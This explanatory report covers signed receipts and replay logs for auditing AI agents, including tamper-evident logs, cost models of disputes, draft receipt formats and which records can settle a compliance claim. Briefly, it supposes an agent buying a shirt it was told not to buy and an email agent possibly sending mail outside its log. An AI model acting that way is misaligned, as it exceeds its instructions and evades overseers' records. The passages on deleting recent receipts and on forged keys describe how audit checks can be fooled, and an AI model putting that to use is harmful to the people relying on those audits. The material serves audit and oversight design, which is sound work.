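# Audit receipts and replay logs for AI agents: how record quality affects the cost of checking and disputing what an agent did

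## What are execution receipts and replay logs, and where would the savings come from?

Execution receipts and replay logs are records of what an AI agent did. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it take actions such as sending email, changing a database or moving money. An execution receipt is a compact, usually signed record of one action, meant to let someone outside the system check it. A replay log is much longer and records the inputs and outputs of all or part of a run in enough detail for a person or program to go through it again. Businesses want both because an action that looked fine at the time may need checking weeks later, or someone may dispute it.

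The underlying cryptography and economics of disputes are decades old, but most research on such records for agents dates from 2026 and consists of designs, prototypes and benchmark tests. There is therefore little evidence yet from companies that improved their records and then measured the savings.

### A contested refund

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent for customer service. A customer writes in because a coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid, and the agent refunds the $180 price. The shop's refund rule requires the customer to confirm before any money moves and caps refunds at $200. A month later the customer complains. She had wanted a replacement, the same grinder now costs $240, and she says she never agreed to a refund.

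A language model only produces text, so it could not move the $180 itself. The software around it, called the harness, reads that text, carries out any requests in it and returns the results to the model. Each such request is a tool call. Here the model produced a tool call for a $180 refund on a particular order, the harness sent the request to the payment company and returned the company's answer, and the model then generated a message to the customer saying that her money was on its way. The trace is the ordered record of the messages, the tool calls, their arguments and their results. Usually the harness writes the trace and the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, keeps it. In this case the operator is the shop, which is also one side of the dispute.

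*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats a claim as checkable only if someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "This refund met the shop's rule as it stood that day" can pass that test if the right records exist, but "Our agent is safe" fails whatever the records contain, because it doesn't identify a policy, a set of actions or a period.

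Suppose the shop has only a debugging log. The line for the refund might give a time, the name of the tool and the word "success". That helps when the payment system crashes, but it contains neither the amount nor any trace of a confirmation. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of a database query that can't be reconstructed because the log omits its arguments and the data it returned. For cases where the surviving record fits both "comply" and "violate", the paper adds a third verdict, "undecidable". It also proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the verdict is undecidable however many events the log holds. The paper calls this "not a deep result", but it means that more lines of the same log would not help the shop answer the customer.

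An execution receipt would help more. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a design in which the model requests a tool call and the software running the agent, called the harness, performs it. The harness then signs and stores a receipt before passing the result to the model. The model has no access to the signing key, so it cannot fabricate a receipt for a refund that never took place. Designs differ in what else a receipt must contain. One specification, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), calls for the identity of any approver and a signature that others can check offline. A receipt that includes the amount shows whether the refund was within the $200 cap. It is weaker evidence that the customer confirmed the refund, because a field reading "confirmed: yes" records the harness's conclusion, not what the customer typed.

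To check whether the customer confirmed, the shop needs the conversation, which a replay log contains. If the agent offered a refund and the customer answered "whatever is quickest", someone has to read the exchange to judge whether that counts as confirming. The simplest use of a replay log is playback, which steps through the run using the model's recorded outputs, without calling the model. Re-execution runs the model again on the recorded inputs and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) treats the material for replay as a separate component of the record, alongside the contract that fixes what the agent may do and the stream of events. An operator can therefore have a sound list of authorised actions and still be unable to reconstruct the run. The drawback of the extra detail is that a replay log is bulky and full of customers' private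 data.

The refund is an easy case in one respect, because a single shop holds nearly all the records. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a harder case, also hypothetical, in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer can show the order, the agent's provider the instruction, and the payment service the charge. All of these records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task the user set.

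### How a record can reveal tampering

When the shop produces a record, the customer can fairly ask whether the shop edited it after she complained. Four techniques are relevant to this question.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function, nobody can practically make a second file with the same fingerprint. The shop could send a bank the hash of the chat on the day of the refund and keep the chat itself private until there is a dispute. The bank could then confirm that the chat the shop produces is the one the shop had that day.

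A digital signature shows who vouched for a record. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly this text. The receipts in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* instead use a keyed hash, for which the same secret both makes and checks the mark. This stops the model from inventing receipts, but the customer cannot check the mark without the secret, and she could forge receipts if she had it. Neither method stops the shop from signing a false statement with its own key. *Notarized Agents* (2026) therefore has the service that receives the agent's call, which here would be the payment company, sign the receipt and file it in a public log.

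A hash chain protects the order and content of a whole log. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if the shop alters the refund entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. But the shop owns the log, so it could hide the change by recalculating every later entry. A checkpoint makes this detectable. It is a fingerprint of the log so far, held by someone the shop cannot force to change it. If the shop rewrites any entry the checkpoint covers, the log will no longer match. The shop can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints protect customers better than monthly ones.

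All four techniques apply only to entries that are in the log. If the harness never logged the customer's message saying "no, send me a new one", the chain is still intact. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) states the general rule that a log's integrity does not guarantee its completeness.

Computer scientists worked out most of this long before language models could call tools. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) covers logging on a machine that an attacker might take over. In the conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. Hashes can't be reversed, so an attacker cannot read or forge entries made before the break-in, but entries made afterward are unprotected. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and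 Druschel, 2007) covers networks whose members distrust each other. Each computer keeps a log of its messages, and the others replay that log through a reference copy of the software. A mismatch exposes a faulty machine, and an honest machine's log can disprove a false accusation. The method requires that the same inputs always give the same outputs, and it has trouble with false reports from outside, such as a weather station recording a light breeze as a gale. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that nobody trusts the log's keeper, just as the customer does not trust the shop. The keeper signs a new checkpoint after every event, and auditors demand proof that later checkpoints agree with earlier ones. By arranging the hashes as a tree instead of a line, Crosby and Wallach cut the proof that one event is in a log of 80 million from about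 800 megabytes to 3 kilobytes. They also warned that a keeper who knows that nobody will audit an entry can alter it undetected. Their tree came into wide use, and *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) identifies it as the method behind Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

Agent software has been slow to adopt tamper-evident records. Nian and colleagues rank records on four levels of protection (none, append-only, hash-chained, signed). Only two approaches in their survey had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

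### A simple cost model

Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, argued that legal procedure should minimise the sum of two things: the cost of errors and the direct cost of running the process. Spending another dollar on procedure to avoid 99 cents' worth of error is a loss. The same accounting works for an agent's actions, with recording and routine checks added. The expected cost per action is

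C = R + qV + pH + W

where R is the cost of recording the action, q the share of actions that somebody checks, V the cost of one check, p the chance of a dispute, H what the parties and the decision-maker spend on handling one, and W the expected loss from wrong verdicts. The last two terms, pH and W, together make up the dispute cost. They stand apart here because a change in the record can lower one and raise the other.

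The figures below are invented only to show how the terms interact. With a debugging log, checking a refund takes a clerk twelve minutes and costs $6, and one disputed refund in five ends in the wrong verdict, at a loss of $180. With a signed replay log, the check takes four minutes and one verdict in twenty is wrong. The last column also assumes a signed replay log, but allows for people changing their behavior in response to it.

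| Cost per refund (invented) | Debugging log | Signed replay log | Signed replay log, more checks and disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording (R) | $0.002 | $0.030 | $0.030 |
| Checks (qV) | 5% × $6 = $0.300 | 5% × $2 = $0.100 | 20% × $2 = $0.400 |
| Handling disputes (pH) | 0.5% × $80 = $0.400 | 0.5% × $40 = $0.200 | 1% × $40 = $0.400 |
| Wrong verdicts (W) | 0.5% × 20% × $180 = $0.180 | 0.5% × 5% × $180 = $0.045 | 1% × 5% × $180 = $0.090 |
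| Total | $0.882 | $0.375 | $0.920 |

If nobody changes their behaviour, the better record saves about 51 cents per refund, even though recording costs fifteen times as much. But lower costs per check lead to more checking, and customers who know a log exists may pursue complaints they would otherwise have dropped. In the last column, the shop checks four times as many refunds, faces twice as many disputes, and pays slightly more than it did with the debugging log. That isn't necessarily a bad result, because the extra checks catch wrong refunds that went unnoticed before and some of the extra complaints are justified. The model includes neither benefit.

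Recording looks like the smallest cost, and some evidence suggests that at least the delay it adds is small. Nian and colleagues report on a program that intercepts each tool call, tests it against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. The test measured only the delay on a prototype, not the cost of storing records, removing private data or paying staff to look after the archive. Every action adds to those costs, but the savings come only from the few actions that somebody checks or contests. In the invented figures, the better record adds 2.8 cents per action. If the agent made nineteen routine lookups for each refund and the shop recorded them all in the same detail, the extra recording would cancel the saving.

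The handling of disputes can move in either direction too, and Posner supplies the reason. Two parties fight a case to the end only if their combined optimism, multiplied by the stakes, exceeds what they would save by settling:

J(P₁ + P₂ − 1) > (cost of fighting) − (cost of settling)

Here J is the amount at stake, P₁ and P₂ are the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of their own chances of winning, and the costs are both sides' combined. Suppose the customer puts her chances at 80% and the shop puts its own at 70%. The left side is then $180 × 0.5, or $90. If fighting costs the two of them $120 and settling costs $20, settling saves $100, which is more than $90, so they settle. If a better record cuts the cost of fighting to $80, settling saves only $60, so they fight, and the dispute costs them $80 instead of $20.

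The same record can also bring the two estimates closer together. If both parties read the chat and their estimates then add up to 1.2 instead of 1.5, the left side falls to $36 and they settle again. Posner expected shared information to raise the settlement rate on the whole, under assumptions he called "special but seemingly plausible", though he noted that it can also encourage a party who had been too pessimistic. The estimates can't converge this way if the replay log stays on the shop's server until the hearing, and a party with a strong document has some reason to hold it back as a surprise.

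A wrong verdict may also cost more than the $180 in the table. In Posner's analysis of accidents, a company that escapes liability through legal error buys too little safety equipment. Similarly, a shop that wins disputes it should lose has less reason to fix its agent.

### When checking is worth its price

The share of actions to check, q, is a choice, and checking is worthwhile only where the result could change a decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works this out for an agent deciding whether to rely on a stored memory, and the same reasoning applies to a refund that has not yet been paid. Suppose a wrongful refund loses $180, holding back costs $20 in delay and annoyance, and there is a 20% chance that the claim is false. Paying without checking has an expected loss of $36, so the shop does better to hold back. Suppose also that a check comes back clean 80% of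 the time and that a clean result leaves a 2% chance that the claim is false. In those cases the shop can pay at an expected loss of $3.60 instead of holding back at $20, which makes the check worth up to 0.8 × $16.40, or about $13. If even a clean result would leave too much doubt to pay, any money spent on the check is wasted. A better record can therefore help by making a check more reliable as well as cheaper.

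Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a related test to the whole economy (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks). In their model, firms automate a task when a machine does it for less than the human wage. Safe deployment needs a further condition: the cost of verifying the result must be below the verification budget, the most that anyone would pay for the check given what is at stake. They write the cost of verification as

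c = w × t / S

where w is the wage of the human checker, t the time it takes for the truth about the outcome to emerge, and S the checker's experience. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation but does little for the checker's time. The model therefore predicts a growing body of work that is cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. Firms deploy agents there anyway, because they keep the gains while much of the harm falls on others. Legal liability pushes the other way, since a firm that must pay for failures will spend more on checks.

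In this argument, records serve as provenance, meaning trustworthy evidence of which model ran, which tools it used and who gave permission. If tamper-evident logs and signatures bring the cost of verification below the budget, a task that firms could not afford to check becomes one they can both automate and check. In the shop example, if one refund in fifty is wrong and a check catches and reverses every mistake, each check is worth 2% of $180, or $3.60. The shop loses money on each check at $6 and gains at $2. A better record may therefore save little until it brings the cost of a check below what the check is worth, at which point the saving jumps. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), another theoretical model, finds similar jumps in the behaviour of individual workers. In that model, a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can make someone switch from checking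 the AI's output to accepting it unchecked.

Catalini and colleagues assume that provenance lowers the cost of verification and derive what would follow, but they do not measure how far any log lowers it. They describe this part of the paper as a sketch and leave the full treatment to a later version. In June 2026, MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) still called the paper a working paper.

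How many tasks could cross the line depends on why they are expensive to check. Provenance shows who did what and with whose permission, but not whether a diagnosis or a legal opinion was right. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), which is also theory, predicts that the cost of verification will fall where evaluation tools are lacking and persist where checking depends on clinical, legal, audit or fiduciary judgment. The refund involves a little of both. The shop can check the cap by arithmetic and the confirmation by reading the chat, but somebody has to look at the grinder to find out whether the lid was really cracked.

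## What does a receipt contain, and how is it checked?

A receipt for the $180 refund is a small file that both people and programs can read. The example below uses the fields required by *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification from February 2026. It adds a sequence number, a hash of the policy text and a link to the previous receipt, which come from other designs. The format is JSON, which stores data as pairs of names and values. All the values are fictional, and three dots stand for the rest of a long hash or signature.

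```json
{
  "payload": {
    "sequence": 4817,
    "previous_receipt_hash": "sha256:9d41...",
    "action": {
      "tool": "payments",
      "operation": "refund",
      "parameters": {
        "order": "A-20391",
        "amount_cents": 18000,
        "currency": "USD"
      },
      "time": "2026-11-03T14:31:20Z"
    },
    "context": {
      "session": "chat-7f2c",
      "earlier_actions": ["orders.lookup"],
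      "conversation_hash": "sha256:51be..."
    },
    "identity": {
      "human_principal": "service-manager-12",
      "service_account": "refunds@shop.example",
      "agent": "support-agent-3",
      "privileges": ["read orders", "issue refunds"]
    },
    "decision": {
      "result": "STEP_UP",
      "policy": "refund-rule",
      "policy_hash": "sha256:a07c...",
      "reason": "customer must confirm"
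    },
    "approval": {
      "approver": "customer-88213",
      "decision": "approved",
      "time": "2026-11-03T14:31:50Z"
    },
    "outcome": {
      "status": "succeeded",
      "payment_reference": "rf-55102"
    }
  },
  "signature": {
    "algorithm": "Ed25519",
    "key_id": "shop-harness-2026",
    "value": "6be2..."
  }
}
```

### The fields

The harness copies the tool, the operation and the exact arguments from the model's tool call. The amount is in cents because programs write decimal fractions differently, and a receipt has to be identical whichever program writes it. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) recommends whole numbers in a small unit for this reason.

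AARM requires a receipt to record the human principal (the person on whose behalf the agent acts), the service account the agent used to log in, the identity of the particular agent instance, and the privileges it had at that moment. In a customer-service chat, it isn't obvious who the human principal is, since the customer types the requests but the agent works for the shop. The example names the manager responsible for the agent. If it named the customer instead, nobody could tell from the receipt who in the shop was answerable for the refund.

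The decision can take five values: ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY (go ahead with changed arguments), STEP_UP (wait for a person's approval) and DEFER (wait for more information). The shop's rule requires the customer to confirm, so the example records STEP_UP and treats her as the approver. Refused actions get receipts too, so if the agent had tried to refund $250 and the harness had blocked it, the attempt would still be on record.

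AARM requires the receipt to identify the policy that applied, but not its version. If the shop raises its cap from $200 to $250 the next month and still calls the rule "refund-rule", the name won't show which cap applied. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, solves this with a policy hash. The operator hashes each policy file, lists the file names with their hashes, and hashes the list. The customer can repeat the calculation and confirm which text was in force only if the shop publishes the files.

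*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a design called AgentBound. Its receipts also record which delegation gave the agent its authority, the version and hash of the owner's rules, and the version of a "site action contract", in which the receiving service describes what an action does and whether it is reversible. In the paper's example, an agent wants to launch an advertising campaign. The delegation permits it, but the owner's rules require review. AgentBound applies the strictest verdict, so the receipt records "Review" and a requirement for human approval. An auditor with the old rules and contracts can rerun this decision without running the language model. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published any test results.

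The context block can make a receipt long. AARM requires the accumulated context at the time of the decision, which includes the original request, earlier actions and the results of earlier tool calls. A receipt with all of that would be close to a replay log. The example receipt contains less than the specification calls for, with a list of earlier actions and a hash of the conversation. The hash is useful only if somebody keeps the conversation.

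Because of the outcome block, the harness has to wait for the payment company's answer before it can sign, so a crash between the payment and the signing would leave a refund with no receipt. Farley instead separates the receipt for the decision from a later one for the execution. After a crash, the decision receipt would still be evidence that the shop had allowed the refund, though not that the money had moved.

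### Making and checking the receipt

JSON lets a program write the same data in many ways, such as with the names in a different order or with extra spaces, and each version gives a different hash. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) gives an example in which the hash of the word hello begins with 2cf24dba, but the hash of the same word inside JSON's quotation marks begins with 5aa762ae. The signer and the checker must therefore agree on one standard form, called the canonical form.

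In Farley's procedure, which fits the example receipt, the harness does the following:

1. It fills in the payload, including the hash of the previous receipt.
2. It puts the payload into canonical form by sorting the names and removing the spaces between items.
3. It signs the result with its private key. The signature method, Ed25519, does its own hashing internally, so the harness must not hash the text first.
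4. It attaches the signature and stores the receipt.
5. It hashes the whole receipt, signature included, and puts that hash into the next receipt.

The customer, or an expert working for her, needs the receipts and the shop's public key:

1. She gets the public key from a source other than the receipt, such as the shop's website or a copy she saved earlier.
2. She puts the payload into canonical form herself.
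3. She checks the signature against that text and the public key.
4. She hashes the previous receipt and compares the result with the link in this one.
5. She compares the end of the chain with a checkpoint, if she has one.

Checkers can easily skip the step of getting the key from a separate source. If they do, a forger can write a false receipt, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key, and the signature will pass. Farley calls a signature checked this way "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. The rule against trusting enclosed keys was added to the draft only after a public test of an earlier version exposed this weakness.

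Exactly what to sign has been hard to define, even in the specifications for these formats. An earlier version of Farley's draft described signing a hash of the canonical text in one section and signing the text itself in others. A reader who built an independent verifier found another contradiction in the next version. Two programs that followed different sections would have rejected each other's honest receipts, which would have looked like tampering to a customer.

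Suppose someone changes one digit, so that 18000 becomes 13000 and the receipt shows a refund of $130. The signature no longer matches the canonical text, and nobody can make a new one without the private key. The shop has the key and could sign the altered receipt, but the link in receipt 4818 would then fail. If the shop also redid the later receipts, a checkpoint made after the refund would expose the change.

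*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of this kind on a signed, chained log. The checker detected a forged signature and changes to an entry's identity, model, timestamp, tool and argument hash, and it identified the correct entry each time. It did not detect the deletion of entries from the end of the log.

Nothing in a chain specifies how many receipts it should have, so an operator can delete the latest ones without breaking it. If the refund is the latest receipt and the shop deletes it, the 4,816 before it still have valid signatures and intact links. Deleting a receipt from the middle would break the next link. Farley points out that the receipt an operator would most like to hide is usually the most recent. In the refund dispute, a month has passed, so the shop would also have to delete a month of later receipts. Deletion is easier in the minutes after a mistake,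 or if the harness starts a new chain for every chat and the refund is the last action in that chat.

A checkpoint that includes the number of receipts closes this gap for the receipts it covers. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) explains how to interpret a comparison between a chain and a checkpoint. If the chain contains the checkpoint's last receipt in the right place and then continues, it has grown since the checkpoint. Any other mismatch shows that the two are inconsistent but does not show why. The shop may have deleted receipts, signed two different histories or made an error. If the checker cannot confirm who signed the checkpoint, it must not report anything against the chain, because otherwise anyone could use a fake checkpoint to make a false accusation. Toraman acknowledges that the existing checking programs for this design break that rule.

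Toraman's design also requires anyone presenting a chain to start from its first receipt, so the customer would need thousands of receipts about other people's orders to check the refund's place in the chain. A tree-shaped log like Crosby and Wallach's avoids this.

### Competing drafts

The formats by Farley, Sahu, xkumakichi and Toraman are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. All four are proposals by individuals, and none has been adopted as a standard. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces or updates it.

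Sahu alone lists seven other drafts for signed or chained records of what agents do. One of them, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), makes the hash chain mandatory and signatures optional. Another, *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026), matches receipt fields to European and American rules. Toraman builds on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a general architecture for public logs. SCITT became a published IETF document in June 2026, but that does not give the agent formats built on it the same status.

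Independent use is also hard to find. Farley lists eleven implementations, but eight come from Farley's own organisation. The other three do not issue receipts. They are a Microsoft toolkit that reads them, an Amazon policy engine that supplies inputs to them, and a public log that can store them.

The drafts differ mainly in how much they reveal, who signs, and whether checking involves an outside log.

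| Draft | Contents | Signer | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farley | Tool name, decision, optional policy hash; no raw arguments | The party that made the decision | Offline, with an optional public log |
| Sahu | Details of the action, preferably as hashes or identifiers | Software beside the agent that enforces the policy | Offline, with an optional outside anchor |
| xkumakichi | Hashes of input and output, success, duration | The agent, and preferably its caller | With the signers' public keys |
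| Toraman | Action, verdict, type of principal, optional policy identity | The issuer, with an optional second signature on the envelope | Offline, or with proof from a public log |

The drafts disagree with AARM and with each other about what a receipt should contain. AARM requires the parameters of the tool call, while Farley forbids raw tool arguments. Under Farley's basic format, the shop's receipt would show that it allowed a refund but not that the amount was $180. Farley also defines a separate receipt for spending, which must include the amount. At the other extreme, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format that includes the messages themselves. Including the full contents makes a receipt easier to use in a dispute, because nobody has to find the original arguments first, but it also exposes customers' data to everyone who checks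 the receipt.

Hashing the arguments does not always keep them secret. xkumakichi warns that anyone with a guess can test it against the hash. An outsider who knows the refund's order number and currency, and knows that the shop never refunds more than $200, has only 20,000 possible amounts in cents to test. A laptop could try them all almost instantly. Farley's optional remedy adds a long random number to each field before hashing. The shop can later reveal the amount and its random number while keeping the other fields secret. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that stores the contents encrypted, with a chain that covers only their hashes and the decisions. The operator can therefore erase old contents without breaking the chain. The log would still show that a refund decision took place, but nobody could recover the arguments from it.

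A second signature helps only if the second signer checks something. In xkumakichi's design, the caller, which delegated the task to the agent, can sign the same text as the agent. It should at least confirm that it delegated this task, for example by hashing the input it sent. Its signature does not show that it saw the result. In AgentBound, the agent signs first, and the enforcement service then signs the receipt together with the agent's signature, so a later change to either part is detectable. But the shop could run both the agent and the enforcement service and hold both keys. Toraman writes, "Separate keys prove only distinct keys". Neither arrangement gives the customer a signature from outside the shop, so some designs have the receiving service sign.

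Sahu favours offline checking because some organisations run agents on machines with no outside connection, and because an auditor may not trust whoever runs a log. But an auditor who has only the receipts cannot tell whether the last ones are missing. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, instead assigns the log to an independent "evidence custodian", while the operator issues the records. A log entry gives the customer a third party's signed proof that the shop registered a receipt, but it doesn't prove that everyone is shown the same history. Somebody has to keep comparing the log's successive states to check that, and Toraman's draft does not assign the job to anyone. No one has published a reproducible demonstration of registering these receipts with an outside log.

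### The delay from signing and chaining

The main measurement comes from the Aegis prototype, for which Nian and colleagues report a median added delay of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call. The delay exceeded 14.7 milliseconds for one call in twenty and 23.1 milliseconds for one in a hundred. At the median, twenty calls would add about a sixth of a second to a run. The delay includes extracting the arguments, sending them to a checking service and scanning them for risks, so the signed, chained record alone would take less time.

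Cryptography probably accounts for a small part of the added time. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, mostly spent verifying signatures. That is roughly a fiftieth of the Aegis median, but the comparison is rough because the two systems do different work, and the laptop test did not cover heavy loads or thousands of agents. Other requirements could easily take longer than signing. AARM recommends measuring how far an action has drifted from the user's original request, and warns that this may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds per action.

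### What a valid receipt proves

If every check succeeds, the customer knows that someone with the shop's private key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. The text may still be false, because the shop, or anyone who steals its key, can produce a chain that passes every check but describes events that never happened. The times come from the harness's own clock. A timestamp from an outside service would show that the receipt existed by a certain moment, but not when the refund took place.

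Farley warns that a receipt recording "allow" shows that the policy permitted an action, not that the action happened. The example receipt also records success, but that is still the harness's account of what the payment company reported. Toraman separates three claims that such a receipt cannot establish: that a named person approved this exact action beforehand, that the system receiving the request reported a particular result, and that the intended effect occurred in the world. For the refund, the evidence for these claims would be the customer's messages, the payment company's own record and her bank statement. Any of these could contradict the receipt even if its signature is valid.

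A false receipt can still help the customer. If the shop's receipt records a successful refund but the payment company has no record of one, the shop cannot easily deny issuing the receipt, because it would have to argue that somebody else had used its key.

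## Which records are enough to settle a claim?

A receipt can pass every check and still leave the customer's complaint unresolved, because it may not cover the point in dispute. The records needed to settle that point depend on exactly what the shop claims about the refund. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* sets out what a claim must contain before records can settle it, and proves that some records can never settle some claims.

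### Fixing the claim in advance

Before anyone gives a verdict, the parties must fix the claim's policy and scope, which records count, who writes them, and the decision rule. Otherwise an operator could read the log first and then choose a period that leaves out a bad week. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. These requirements come from accounting, where practitioners following the international standard ISAE 3000 check whether suitable criteria and obtainable evidence exist before they accept an engagement.

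For the shop, "our customers approve every refund" might become "every refund the agent issued in November 2026 met version 3 of the refund rule". The records needed to settle this claim would be the payment company's list of refunds, the harness's receipts and the saved chats. The new wording covers less than the slogan because it leaves out refunds issued by staff and everything before November.

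A claim of this form can receive one of three verdicts:

- It is contradicted if the records establish that an authenticated action within its scope broke the policy.
- It is supported if there is evidence that the records include every action in scope, and each of those actions complied.
- Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

### Different histories, identical records

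The paper's central result, the "same records" lemma, concerns sound decision rules, which never return "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. If two possible histories leave exactly the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable".

The proof relies on the rule reading only the records, which means it gives the same verdict for both histories. The claim is true in one history and false in the other, so either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong for one of them, and the verdict must be "undecidable".

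The shop's refund rule, with its required confirmation and $200 cap, shows how this works in four invented histories:

| What happened | Met the rule? | Debugging log | Log that includes the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180, customer confirmed | Yes | refund, success | refund, $180, success |
| $180, no confirmation | No | refund, success | refund, $180, success |
| $250, customer confirmed | No | refund, success | refund, $250, success |
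| $250, no confirmation | No | refund, success | refund, $250, success |

All four histories look the same in the debugging log and only one meets the rule, so the verdict is "undecidable". Adding the amount to the log separates the $180 refunds from the $250 ones. The two $250 histories still look alike, but both break the rule, so their verdict is "contradicted". The verdict for the $180 refund stays "undecidable" until a record shows whether the customer confirmed.

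Wang (2026), in *Can ODRL Compliance Be Determined from Logs?*, gives the same criterion in a general form. ODRL is a language for writing permissions, prohibitions and duties that software can process, and the paper is a position paper for a workshop of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Let Ω be the function that turns a history into the evidence left behind, and D the fact in question, such as whether the agent complied. Compliance is determinable from the evidence exactly when D has the same value for all histories that share the same evidence. In that case there is a function g, a decision table, for which

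D = g(Ω).

If two possible histories leave the same evidence but differ in D, the evidence is inadequate. Wang suggests a program that would group the possible histories by the evidence they leave, then print either the decision table or a pair that shows the evidence is inadequate. Whoever designs the log could use that pair to find a field worth recording, one that separates the two histories. The program is only a proposal, and someone would have to list the possible histories. If the list left out the refund without a confirmation, the program would wrongly approve a log that records only amounts.

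Nian and colleagues prove a closely related proposition about missing fields. In their proof, a rule is decidable only if the relevant entries together contain every field the rule needs, so one missing field makes every rule that depends on it undecidable. Without the amount, the shop could not check its $200 cap, a daily limit on refunds, or a requirement that a manager approve anything above $150.

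This proposition is too strict for a rule with several parts. It implies that a log with no confirmation field leaves the whole refund rule undecidable, but the table shows that a $250 refund breaks the rule with or without confirmation. The shop can avoid the problem by treating the cap and the confirmation as two rules and checking each against the fields it needs.

### Why one exception can refute a claim

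The lemma implies that a general claim is much easier to refute than to support. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses a simple model in which the audited party may omit its own actions from its records but never invents any. In this model, independent writers, such as a payment company, accurately record whatever passes through their systems.

Under these assumptions, one authentic receipt for $250 is enough to refute the claim that every November refund met the rule. To support the claim, the shop has to rule out a forbidden refund that it never recorded. Suppose such a refund could have happened without changing any independent record. Then for every history in which the claim is true, there is another with the same records and one extra, forbidden refund that the shop left out of its log. By the lemma, no sound rule can then return "supported".

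The paper also concludes from this argument that signatures, hash chains and checkpoints cannot make up for missing coverage. In one experiment it cites, a hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness detected them all. The paper applies the same argument to policies that require a person's approval. If only the audited party recorded the approval, the claim again lacks support, because the same records could exist without the approval.

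Refuting a claim can also require a complete record, if the violation is that something did not happen. The customer says she never confirmed. A chat with no confirmation in it proves this only if the chat is complete up to the moment of the refund, since she might have confirmed in a message that the shop failed to save. She doesn't need a complete list of November refunds, because her complaint concerns a single refund that both sides agree took place.

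### The email case

The paper applies the method to a hypothetical email agent at a firm, using records constructed for teaching, not taken from a real run. The agent reads one folder of documents, summarises it and sends emails, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email".

The firm's policy, P-7, requires a grant for each external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission, issued before an action, that names what may be done and who approved it. Under P-7, it must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved it. The auditor is checking the claim that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. Three systems wrote the records: the agent, the authorization server that issues grants, and the mail gateway that all external email must pass through. The auditor could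 find the evidence in any of five states.

In state A, the only record is the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent write to any address. A configuration doesn't record any emails, so the claim is undecidable.

In state B, the three logs match for one email. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later to the approved recipient, with a matching attachment hash. This email met the policy. Proving the claim about March would still require a similar match for every other delivery.

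State C involves an email to a press address. The agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm the email in the chat interface, but neither that log nor the server's log contains a grant for it. If the server's log is complete for the period, this one email contradicts the claim. The records do not show whether the person who clicked meant to send it.

In state D, the agent's entry for another email lists no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the auditor should report the verdict on this email as undecidable, not as a violation, and report the lost log as a separate failure.

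In state E, the agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. That email stays undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

State C also shows that whether a record is enough depends on the policy's wording. A click in the chat interface did not satisfy P-7 because P-7 requires a grant from the server. The shop's rule requires only that the customer confirm, so a clear "yes, refund me" in an authentic chat would satisfy it. The paper does not test its method on real auditors. It proposes a trial that would plant violations, delete some of the records, and measure correct verdicts, false accusations and the time per check.

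### Five dimensions of a usable record

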